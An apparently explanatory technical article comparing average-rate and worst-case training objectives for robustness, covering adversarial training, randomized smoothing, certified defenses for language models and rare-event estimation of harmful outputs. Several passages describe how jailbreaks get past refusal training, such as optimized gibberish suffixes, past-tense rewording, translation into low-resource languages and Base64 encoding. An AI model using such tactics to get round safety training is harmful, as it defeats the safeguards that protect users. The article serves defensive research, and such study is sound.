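# Training AI systems against how often they behave badly versus against their worst case

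## What does each objective ask of a model?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its loss, a score of how badly it performs. Developers normally average the loss over a large collection of examples, and this average can be low even when the model still fails in rare cases. For example, a language model that answers nearly every question safely may still explain how to make a poison if a user words the request oddly. An image classifier with high accuracy may mislabel a photograph after someone changes its pixels too slightly to see. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes such failures in language models to the averaging.

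Researchers have tried two kinds of objective. A *volume objective* is a training loss that lowers the average probability of bad behavior over a stated distribution of inputs or outputs. A *worst-case objective* lowers the loss at the most damaging input in a stated set. It is an open question which protects better against attacks not used in training, and how much that protection reduces accuracy, adds computing time and increases refusals of harmless requests.

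### The two objectives in symbols

Both objectives require a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, a distribution $D$ that gives the probability of each input, and a test $C$ that returns 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other. Wu and Hilton (2024) use these parts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their test only checks whether the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) is a particular one, but they suggest more elaborate tests, such as having a second language model read a piece of code and answer whether it contains bugs.

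The worst-case objective also needs a *threat set*, the changes that an attacker is assumed to be able to make to an input. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines it as a neighborhood around each input that includes the input itself. For images, the neighborhood is usually every picture whose pixel values are all within some small distance of the original's. Text has no such obvious measure of distance, and an attacker can reword a request, translate it or append a string of gibberish. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of defining a realistic threat set among the reasons adversarial training falls short on language models.

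The volume objective is then an expectation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,C(f_\theta(x))\,\big]$$

Since $C$ is always 0 or 1, its expectation is the probability of bad behavior. A yes-or-no test gives a training algorithm no slope to follow, so developers replace it with a smooth loss $\ell$ that falls as the model gives more probability to the right answer $y$. They can also add random noise $\delta$ to each input and average over the noise. The matching measurement is *probabilistic robustness*, which *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. With or without noise, a failure counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

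The worst-case objective replaces the random change with the most harmful one in the threat set $\Delta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each training example, the inner step of the formula finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer step averages the resulting losses over all examples, as before, and chooses the weights that make this average small. So only the inner step concerns a worst case, and an input outside the neighborhood of every training example has no effect on the training loss.

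Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) use this structure in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* to diagnose weaknesses in language-model defenses. They distinguish the *population robust risk*, which averages the inner maximum over everything people might really write, from the *empirical robust risk*, which averages it over a finite training set. A model can fail because the search for the inner maximum was weak or because the training set covered too little of what people might write. In their view, researchers have worked hard on the search and neglected the coverage. That would explain why a model can refuse an optimized attack string but comply when the same request is put in the past tense or translated into a language with little training data.

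With text, a developer must also choose where the outer average stops and the inner maximum begins. The developer can treat each phrasing of a request as a separate example and average over phrasings, or treat the request as the example and its phrasings as the threat set, and take the maximum over them. These choices give different objectives even when the model's failures are the same.

### Between the mean and the maximum

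The strict maximum gives a single bad perturbation as much weight as a thousand. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, consider this too conservative and propose a tolerance $\rho$. An example counts as a failure only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbations, drawn from a chosen distribution, lead to an error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbf{1}\big\{\Pr_{\delta}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\big) > \rho\big\}\Big]$$

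The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. At $\rho=0$ this is the worst-case objective, except that it ignores failures with probability zero. For losses that are not yes-or-no, the tolerance version uses the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. In finance, this number is called value at risk.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found that this version is flawed because it gives no extra weight to the original, unperturbed input. If a classifier gets a photograph wrong but gets nearly all slightly altered copies of it right, the loss is zero. They construct a classifier that mislabels one of its two data points and still has zero loss. They fix this by taking, for each example, the larger of the ordinary loss on the original and the tolerance loss on its neighbors,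 so that a wrong answer on the original always counts.

The threshold also makes the tolerance version hard to optimize, so Robey and colleagues train on a substitute, *conditional value at risk* or CVaR. This is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction $p$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(\ell) = \min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \tfrac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

At the minimum, $\alpha$ is the loss at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term is that fraction's average excess over $\alpha$. (Robey and colleagues label the same quantity by $1-p$ instead of $p$.) When $p=1$, the worst fraction includes every perturbation, so CVaR equals the mean. As $p$ shrinks toward zero, CVaR approaches the maximum, again leaving aside failures of probability zero. CVaR is never lower than the tolerance loss at the same fraction, so a low CVaR guarantees a low tolerance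 loss. For a yes-or-no loss, if a fraction $t$ of perturbations fail, CVaR over the worst $p$ is $t/p$, or 1 if $t$ is larger than $p$. Bungert and colleagues use this form.

Whereas CVaR moves from random noise toward the worst cases, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) moves from deliberate attacks back toward typical cases. It treats the attacks that a search finds as samples from an "adversarial distribution", so ordinary adversarial training becomes an average over that distribution. Its own method instead gives each sample a weight that shrinks exponentially as the loss grows.

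### Two models compared

The table compares two hypothetical language models on a large set of harmful requests, each of which a user can phrase in many equally likely ways. Model A fails on 1% of the phrasings of every request. Model B fails on all phrasings of 2% of the requests and on none of the others. Each row shows scores calculated over the phrasings of each request and then averaged over requests, as in the formulas above.

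| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over phrasings | 1% | 2% | A |
| CVaR, worst half of phrasings | 2% | 2% | tie |
| CVaR, worst 10% of phrasings | 10% | 2% | B |
| Worst phrasing | 100% | 2% | B |
| Tolerance of 5% | 0% | 2% | A |

Model B gets 2% in every row because the phrasings of a given request either all fail or all succeed, so it doesn't matter which of them are counted. Model A fails on a small share of the phrasings of every request. As the measure narrows to the worst phrasings, those failures make up more of what is counted, and under the strict maximum every request counts as a failure. The tolerance row changes abruptly at 1%, since Model A passes every request at that tolerance or higher and fails every request at any lower one.

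Model B's advantage also depends on taking the worst case separately for each request. If the phrasings of all requests are pooled, CVaR over the worst 10% of the pool is 10% for A and 20% for B, which reverses the order. The maximum over the pool is 100% for both.

Whether that grouping makes sense depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs the answer to one particular request, and can find the phrasing that works, will always succeed against A but will succeed against B only if the request is among the 2% that B fails on. Someone who would accept any harmful answer can get one from either model. A user who asks once, in ordinary words, is safer with A.

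### Chance in the input and chance in the response

Language models normally choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and instructions the next. The example leaves out this randomness, since each phrasing in it either works or does not. Wu and Hilton remove it by making their models always output the most probable token, so the only randomness is in the choice of input.

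*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) separates variation across queries from variation across sampled responses to the same query. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled response shows the bad behavior, then studies how this probability varies across queries. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that one query in a hundred always elicits the behavior, or that every query elicits it 1% of the time. *Worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among the queries drawn, is 100% in the first case, once the draw includes a query that always works, and 1% in the second. *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one half, it is 1% in the first case and zero in the second. The paper also defines *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one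 bad output when each of many queries gets a single response, which is the same in both cases if the queries are drawn independently.

A tester who looks only at a model's most probable response will miss failures that appear only in less likely ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that tests of this kind wrongly indicated success in both alignment and *unlearning*, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. To account for the less likely responses, we can replace $C(f_\theta(x))$ in the formulas with its average over sampled responses. The worst-case objective then takes the maximum of this average over prompts, rather than a maximum over the model's possible responses.

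### Four ways of training

For a large network the inner maximum is generally impossible to compute exactly, as Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, explain. Methods have to approximate it from one side or the other:

$$\text{loss at the attack found} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{computed bound}$$

*Adversarial training* approximates the worst case by searching the threat set for a damaging input and training the model on what it finds. A low loss on the inputs it finds doesn't prove the model is safe, because a better search might find a worse one.

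*Certified training* minimizes the right-hand side, which is an upper bound on the loss across the whole threat set. A low enough bound proves that no permitted change can alter the prediction.

*Refusal training* fine-tunes a language model to decline harmful requests, using example answers or people's preferences between answers. It therefore has a volume objective over whatever prompts the developers collected. According to Hu and colleagues, it reduces harmful output in normal use, but Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) note in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that models trained this way are still vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce what it learned to refuse.

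*Latent adversarial training* works like adversarial training, but it perturbs the model's internal activations instead of the input. Some of the resulting internal states don't correspond to any real input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) suggest that this freedom could help the method find failures for which developers have no examples.

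### What counts as a novel attack

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, apply the word "unforeseen" to attacks that a model did not encounter in training. Dai and colleagues give it a stricter meaning. Let $S$ be the threat set in training and $T$ the attacker's threat set. If $T$ lies inside $S$, the adversary is foreseen, and a low worst-case loss on $S$ guarantees a low one on $T$. If $T$ contains all of $S$ and more, the adversary is unforeseen and the guarantee disappears. With $L$ for the true worst-case loss and $\hat L$ for the one measured on training data, the shortfall splits into two parts:

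$$L_T - \hat L_S \;=\; (L_T - L_S) \;+\; (L_S - \hat L_S)$$

The first bracket measures how much worse the model does because it was trained against too small a threat set, and the second how much worse it does because it was trained on too few examples. Collecting more examples of the same sort reduces the second but may not change the first.

Most experiments use a looser standard than Dai's. Casper and colleagues, for example, test on whole classes of attack that they held out of training, whether or not those classes contain the training attacks. By this standard, an attack is novel if its kind was absent from training, so a new gibberish suffix from an optimizer used in training doesn't count. A harmful request in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, does count if the model's safety training contained only plain language.

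The distinction is less clear for language than for images. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) classes Base64 prompts among inputs that appeared in pretraining, a model's first training on large amounts of text, but that safety training covered poorly. The model can therefore read these prompts even though they are new to the defense. Past-tense requests are even harder to classify. Hu and colleagues treat them as natural inputs that the training set happened to miss, which puts them in Dai's second bracket. A developer who counts rewording as something attackers do would put them in the first. According to *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, most jailbreaks recombine a common stock of tactics, so a defense may stop an "unseen" attack because it was already exposed to every tactic in it.

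## If bad inputs are very rare, is the worst case safe?

No, a classifier's errors can make up a tiny share of the possible inputs and still lie close to almost every one of them. Researchers have worked this out mainly for images, which have a natural distance. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. The *error set* $E$ is every input the classifier gets wrong. Its volume is the probability that a randomly perturbed image lands in it, and a volume objective with noise lowers this probability. The worst case depends instead on the distance from an image to the nearest point of $E$.

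### Why high dimensions bring errors close

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use Gaussian noise to connect volume to distance. The noise adds a separate random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value in an image. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has $n = 3{,}072$ values. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise moves the image a total distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{n} = 5.54$, but typically only about 0.1 along any one direction fixed in advance.

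Suppose the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry an image across it. If 1% of noisy copies cross, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.233. An attacker who moves the image straight toward the boundary needs a step less than a twentieth as long as the typical noise. In three dimensions, the attacker would have no such advantage, because the typical noise would be only 0.17 long, which is shorter than the step needed.

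Real error sets have more complicated shapes, but the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* covers all of them. Let $\mu$ be the error rate in noise, and let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. If $\mu$ is less than one half, then

$$\text{median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The right-hand side is positive because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative for any $\mu$ below one half. The limit comes from growing the error set outward by the same distance in every direction. The median distance is how far the set must grow to hold half of the noisy images. Of all sets that start with the same probability, a half-space must grow the farthest, so it has the largest possible median distance.

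For $\sigma = 0.1$ the limits are:

| Error rate in noise | Largest possible median distance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.233 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.372 |
| 1 in a million | 0.475 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.600 |

Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the limit. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much stronger noise, $\sigma = 0.6$, the error rate would have to fall below $10^{-15}$ for the limit to exceed 5.

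The inequality applies to noisy images, so it doesn't determine how far the original image is from an error. For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier makes errors only on images more than 5.7 away from a particular original. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies are that far away, and a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, compared with 5.7 for the original. If the errors fill a half-space, the formula gives the original's distance exactly. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also works for the originals in a trained network.

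### Errors in trained networks

Ford and colleagues ran that experiment on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand categories. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error by following the slope of the loss. For most images, the error they found was about as far away as the half-space formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

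Ford and colleagues also compared the distance from noisy images to the nearest error with the isoperimetric limit. All five networks were close to the limit, so errors could be much farther from noisy images only if the networks made fewer errors in noise. Developers can therefore check a proposed defense by measuring its accuracy in noise, which is much easier than finding the worst perturbation. Ford and colleagues tried this on a group of published defenses that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved accuracy in noise.

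The half-space picture did not hold for a network adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. That network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, a shortcut that cancels small changes. Training against the worst case can therefore move errors farther from clean images while making them more common in noise.

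No known formula gives the correct label for a photograph, so it is hard to tell how rare a network's errors are. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by using an artificial task, often known as Adversarial Spheres. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same center, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the network must identify which sphere the point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

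They then searched for errors, keeping the search on the sphere so that every point it reached was a legitimate input with a known label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, though that doesn't prove there were none.

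A simpler network in the same study shows how such errors arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly only if each coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. The network reached a perfect solution with unlimited training data, but when it was trained on a million examples, most of its coefficients fell outside that range, even though it made no errors on 20 million test points. On a random point, the errors from coefficients that are too large nearly cancel the errors from those that are too small. An attacker can pick a point that lies mostly along directions where the coefficients are all too large or all too small.

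Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and kept training it to lower the average loss. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps they could find errors again. This happened because training used a smooth loss in place of the yes-or-no test, and that loss still rewarded the network for becoming more confident on typical points even when it made no errors.

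### A small volume does not guarantee distance

When the volume of errors isn't zero, the isoperimetric inequality sets a maximum distance from most noisy images to the nearest error, but no minimum, so errors can be rare and still close. Suppose that a classifier with $\sigma = 0.1$ errs only in a flat slab 0.00000025 thick, at a distance of 0.01 from an image. About one noisy copy of the image in a million lands in the slab. The table's upper limit on the median distance is 0.475 for that error rate, but the median noisy copy is only about 0.07 from the slab. Making the slab thinner lowers the volume toward zero and leaves the distances from the image and its noisy copies almost unchanged.

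The network on the spheres was somewhat like this. For a given error rate, errors are farthest from other points when they form a single cap. If the network's errors had formed a cap at an average distance of 0.18, its error rate would have been about 3 in 100,000. The 10 million test points on the inner sphere would have included roughly 300 errors, but there were none. So the network's errors were rarer than in such a cap, and on average at least as close to other points.

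Gilmer and colleagues constructed two hypothetical error sets for real images, the MNIST digits. One set contains 1% of the digits and is on average 6.59 away from a digit. The other contains only 0.01% of the digits but is on average 0.084 away. The smaller set is closer because its boundary cuts across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. An ordinary network they trained fell in between, with an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3.

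Even a classifier that makes no errors on ordinary inputs may be open to attack. Dohmatob derives limits on robustness that depend only on how the classes of data are arranged (*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, 2020). If an attacker can move examples of two different classes to the same point, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong.

Several theorems go further, implying that errors near natural images are inevitable in high dimensions if each class of images is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption on three collections of images at several resolutions. They found that each class instead occupies a region that shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With their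 measurements, one of the best-known theorems gives only a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

Attacks still became easier at higher resolution. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold as resolution rose from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), considers it unlikely that geometry alone explains adversarial examples in practice. This objection does not apply to the inequality that Ford and colleagues use, because they add the noise themselves and know it is Gaussian.

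### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

A low error rate in noise can guarantee the worst case if developers also change how the classifier makes its predictions. The method is *randomized smoothing*, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee. It starts with any base classifier $f$ and builds a smoothed classifier $g$, which adds noise to the input many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

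$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose that $f$ gives the right answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, with $p$ above one half. An attacker now shifts $x$ by $\delta$, and the question is how far that share can fall. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers with the same $p$, it falls fastest when the errors fill a half-space lying directly in the path of the shift. The boundary of that half-space is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, and the shift brings the input closer to it by $\|\delta\|$, the length of $\delta$. The share of right answers after the shift is then

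$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right answer keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

No classifier with the same $p$ can do worse than the half-space, so the smoothed prediction holds against every shift shorter than this radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 = 1.16$. At least 91% of the noisy copies are still classified correctly after a shift of length 0.5, and at least 63% after a shift of length 1. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to one half, so the smoothed prediction can change.

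The radius has the same formula as the isoperimetric limit, with $p = 1-\mu$. The limit is the greatest possible median distance from a noisy image to an error of the base classifier $f$, while the radius is a distance within which no attack can change the prediction of the smoothed classifier $g$. In the example with the thin slab of errors, $f$ fails 0.01 away from the image, but so few noisy copies land in the slab that they barely affect the vote, and $g$ is safe out to 0.475.

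Developers can therefore train $f$ for accuracy in random noise, which is a volume objective, and still obtain a worst-case guarantee for $g$. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers this way, by adding Gaussian noise to ordinary training images. Smoothing also works with a network of any size or design, whereas methods that compute bounds layer by layer must be adapted to the network. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was provably right on 49% of test images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 3, which required more noise, the figures were 12% and 44%. A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value across its full range, or a thousand pixel values by about 3% of that range each.

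The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so developers have to estimate it from samples. Even if $f$ is right on all of 1,000 noisy copies, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.46 $\sigma$. A radius of 4 $\sigma$ takes on the order of 100,000 samples. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify the 50,000 ImageNet test images at that sample size at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

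*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation needed by weakening the guarantee. Its method keeps the existing classifier and calibrates a faster test that approves or rejects each prediction. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs of the network per image, while the faster test approved 56% with 51 runs. The test's guarantee still covers every perturbation within the radius, but it holds only on average over images. In this experiment, an attack could change the prediction and still get it approved for at most 5% of inputs on average.

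Recent versions of smoothing often put a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier so that the classifier receives cleaned images instead of noisy ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned images differ from real ones in ways that cause the classifier to make mistakes. They searched for the noise that causes the most damaging differences and trained the classifier on the resulting images, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The adversarial search improved performance on random noise, which in turn enlarged the worst-case guarantee.

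However the model is trained, the certificate covers only perturbations smaller than the radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that accuracy under Gaussian noise alone can't certify a larger radius. A small rotation or a change in lighting can alter many pixels at once and easily exceed it.

### Why text resists the same step

Smoothing requires a distance that measures how much the attacker changed the input, and a noise distribution that matches that distance. There is no agreed choice of either for text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several distances in use. Some count edits, such as the number of tokens that an attacker substitutes, inserts or deletes. Others compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Edit counts are a poor guide to meaning, since adding the word "not" is one edit and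 a faithful paraphrase may take dozens. Embedding distances track meaning better, but which texts count as similar depends on the embedding model, especially in specialized fields.

Noise has a similar problem. According to *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), corrupting 10% of a text's characters changes its tokens six to ten times as much as corrupting 10% of its words, so no single noise level could serve as $\sigma$. Gaussian noise can't be added to the tokens themselves, because they are separate items in a vocabulary, with nothing halfway between two of them.

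Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use masking instead of noise. They show the model a random selection of the user's tokens, ask whether those tokens call for a refusal, and take a majority vote over many selections. Suppose a request has 20 tokens and the model sees two at a time. One replaced token appears in 10% of the selections, so it can't change the verdict if that verdict originally had more than 60% of the vote. At least one of five replaced tokens appears in about 45% of selections, so the verdict then needs about 95%. If the model sees ten tokens at a time, a single replaced token appears in half the selections, and even a unanimous vote guarantees nothing.

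A strong certificate therefore requires the model to recognize a harmful request from a few scattered words, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune it on masked prompts. They report that the success rate of gradient-based jailbreaks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. Their certificates deserve less confidence than these measurements, because the condition they use would certify robustness to one replaced token on a bare majority even when the model sees half of the tokens, which the count above rules out.

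SmoothLLM, an earlier defense, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are jailbroken. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a guarantee for it that assumes the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails once at least $k$ of its characters change. This assumption is plausible for the gibberish suffixes that optimizers produce. But a persuasive story in plain English usually still works with a few typos, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

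Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a better distance measure wouldn't solve the problem. For images, a small distance is a proxy for the correct label staying the same, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. But a language model should never give out certain instructions, no matter how the request compares with any earlier one. An attacker therefore has no reason to stay close to a particular prompt, and can leave the certified region just by writing a new one.

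## How is rare bad behavior measured, and can a model be trained on the measurement?

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to draw $n$ inputs at random and count the failures. This stops working when the rate falls much below $1/n$, because the count is then almost always zero. Wu and Hilton point out that a tester who sees no failures can't tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Suppose a behavior occurs on one input in 10 million and a tester draws 65,536 samples. In more than 99% of such tests, the behavior never appears. In the rest, a single appearance gives an estimate about 150 times too high. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes roughly a hundred appearances, and therefore about a billion samples.

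Failures this rare still matter when many people use a model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, would give about one harmful answer a day.

Training on a volume objective has the same limit, because it also estimates an average from samples. If a failure never appears in the training data, the loss does not directly penalize it. Wu and Hilton call estimating such small probabilities *low probability estimation*. It is appealing partly because a good enough estimate could itself serve as a training loss.

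### Dividing the problem into easier parts

For a small network with a few numerical inputs, such as a controller that steers a robot by its distance sensors, a program can measure the unsafe share of inputs without sampling. The possible inputs form a box with one side for each sensor's range. The program computes bounds on the network's output over the box. If the bounds prove every input safe, the program adds nothing to the unsafe volume, and if they prove every input unsafe, it adds the box's full volume. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the check on each half.

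Suppose a controller has one input between 0 and 1 and is unsafe above 0.7. A cut at 0.5 shows that the lower half is safe. A cut at 0.75 shows that the top quarter is unsafe, and a cut at 0.625 shows that another eighth is safe. The unsafe share must now lie between 0.25 and 0.375, and further cuts narrow that range toward 0.3. The drawback is that the number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range once produces 32 boxes for five sensors, but more than $10^{900}$ for a CIFAR-10 image.

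*Multilevel splitting* keeps random sampling but breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It needs a score $s(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to failure, with failure at some level $\tau$. With thresholds $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = \tau$,

$$\Pr(s(x)\ge\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(s(x)\ge L_k \,\big|\, s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

The program can estimate a probability of one in a billion in nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, it might keep the 100 highest-scoring inputs out of 1,000, set the threshold at the lowest of their scores, and copy them until it has 1,000 again. It then alters the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a score below the threshold. This spreads the copies across the inputs that meet the threshold, and the next step starts with these altered copies.

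Researchers had used splitting on image classifiers, where small random changes to the pixels are easy to make. Text changes only in whole tokens, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a model's internal activations instead. The method fits a probability distribution to the final layer's activations and uses as its score the margin by which the model ranks the target token above every other token. The estimate depends on how well the distribution fits, and some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any text.

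*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a model's responses. As the responses grow, the researchers repeatedly use the model's internal activations to estimate which partial responses are most likely to end in the rare event, and shift more of the sampling to those. All the samples come from the original model, so they don't have to train a second one.

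### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, under which failures are common. It then weights each sample to correct for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under the original distribution $D$, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}\big[C(f_\theta(x))=1\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(f_\theta(x))\right]$$

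For example, suppose a model fails only on prompts containing a particular phrase, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester draws 1,000 prompts from a proposal that includes the phrase a tenth of the time, and the model fails on about 100 of them. Each failure has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$, so the estimate is $100 \times 10^{-5}/1{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, which is the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 10%. Random sampling would need more than 100 million prompts to be as accurate.

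The weights can't make up for failures that the proposal never produces. Suppose the model also fails on a second phrase that is ten times as common as the first, but the tester doesn't know about it and leaves its frequency unchanged. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. About 99% of tests with 1,000 prompts would miss the second phrase and still give an estimate near one in a million. In the other 1%, a prompt with the second phrase would get a weight of about 1 and push the estimate to about one in a thousand. The estimates are right on average, but nearly all of them are far too low.

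Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. Let $\mu$ be the true probability, $N$ the number of samples and $r$ the share of the proposal's samples that fail. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term is large when failures are still scarce under the proposal. In the second term, $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of the different ways of failing, and is zero if it raises them all by the same factor. In the example with one phrase, $r = 0.1$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, which gives the error of about 10%. The second phrase makes $\chi^2$ very large, but a tester who has never seen that phrase can't measure $\chi^2$.

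Wu and Hilton designed two proposal distributions for language models. Both use the gradient of the target token's score to decide which input tokens to make more common. The independent-token method adjusts each position in the prompt separately. The Metropolis–Hastings method takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Wu and Hilton adapted this walk from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

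### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling returns zero unless it finds at least one failing input, but *activation extrapolation* can give a positive estimate without one. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the resulting activations or token scores, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the bad output. Wu and Hilton's simplest version measures how far the target token's score is below the highest score and treats that gap as normally distributed.

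Their better version, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* or QLD, gets $n^2$ synthetic samples from $n$ real ones. It records the list of activations just before the model's final step for each of $n$ inputs, and rescales the lists so that different directions are uncorrelated. It then splits each one into a part $a$ that lies along a single chosen direction and a remainder $b$. The chosen direction points from the average activation toward the nearest one that would produce the target token. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, the $a$ from any input could equally well have occurred with the $b$ from any other. QLD therefore pairs every $a$ with every $b$ and reports the share of pairs that would produce the target:

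$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\big\}\Big|$$

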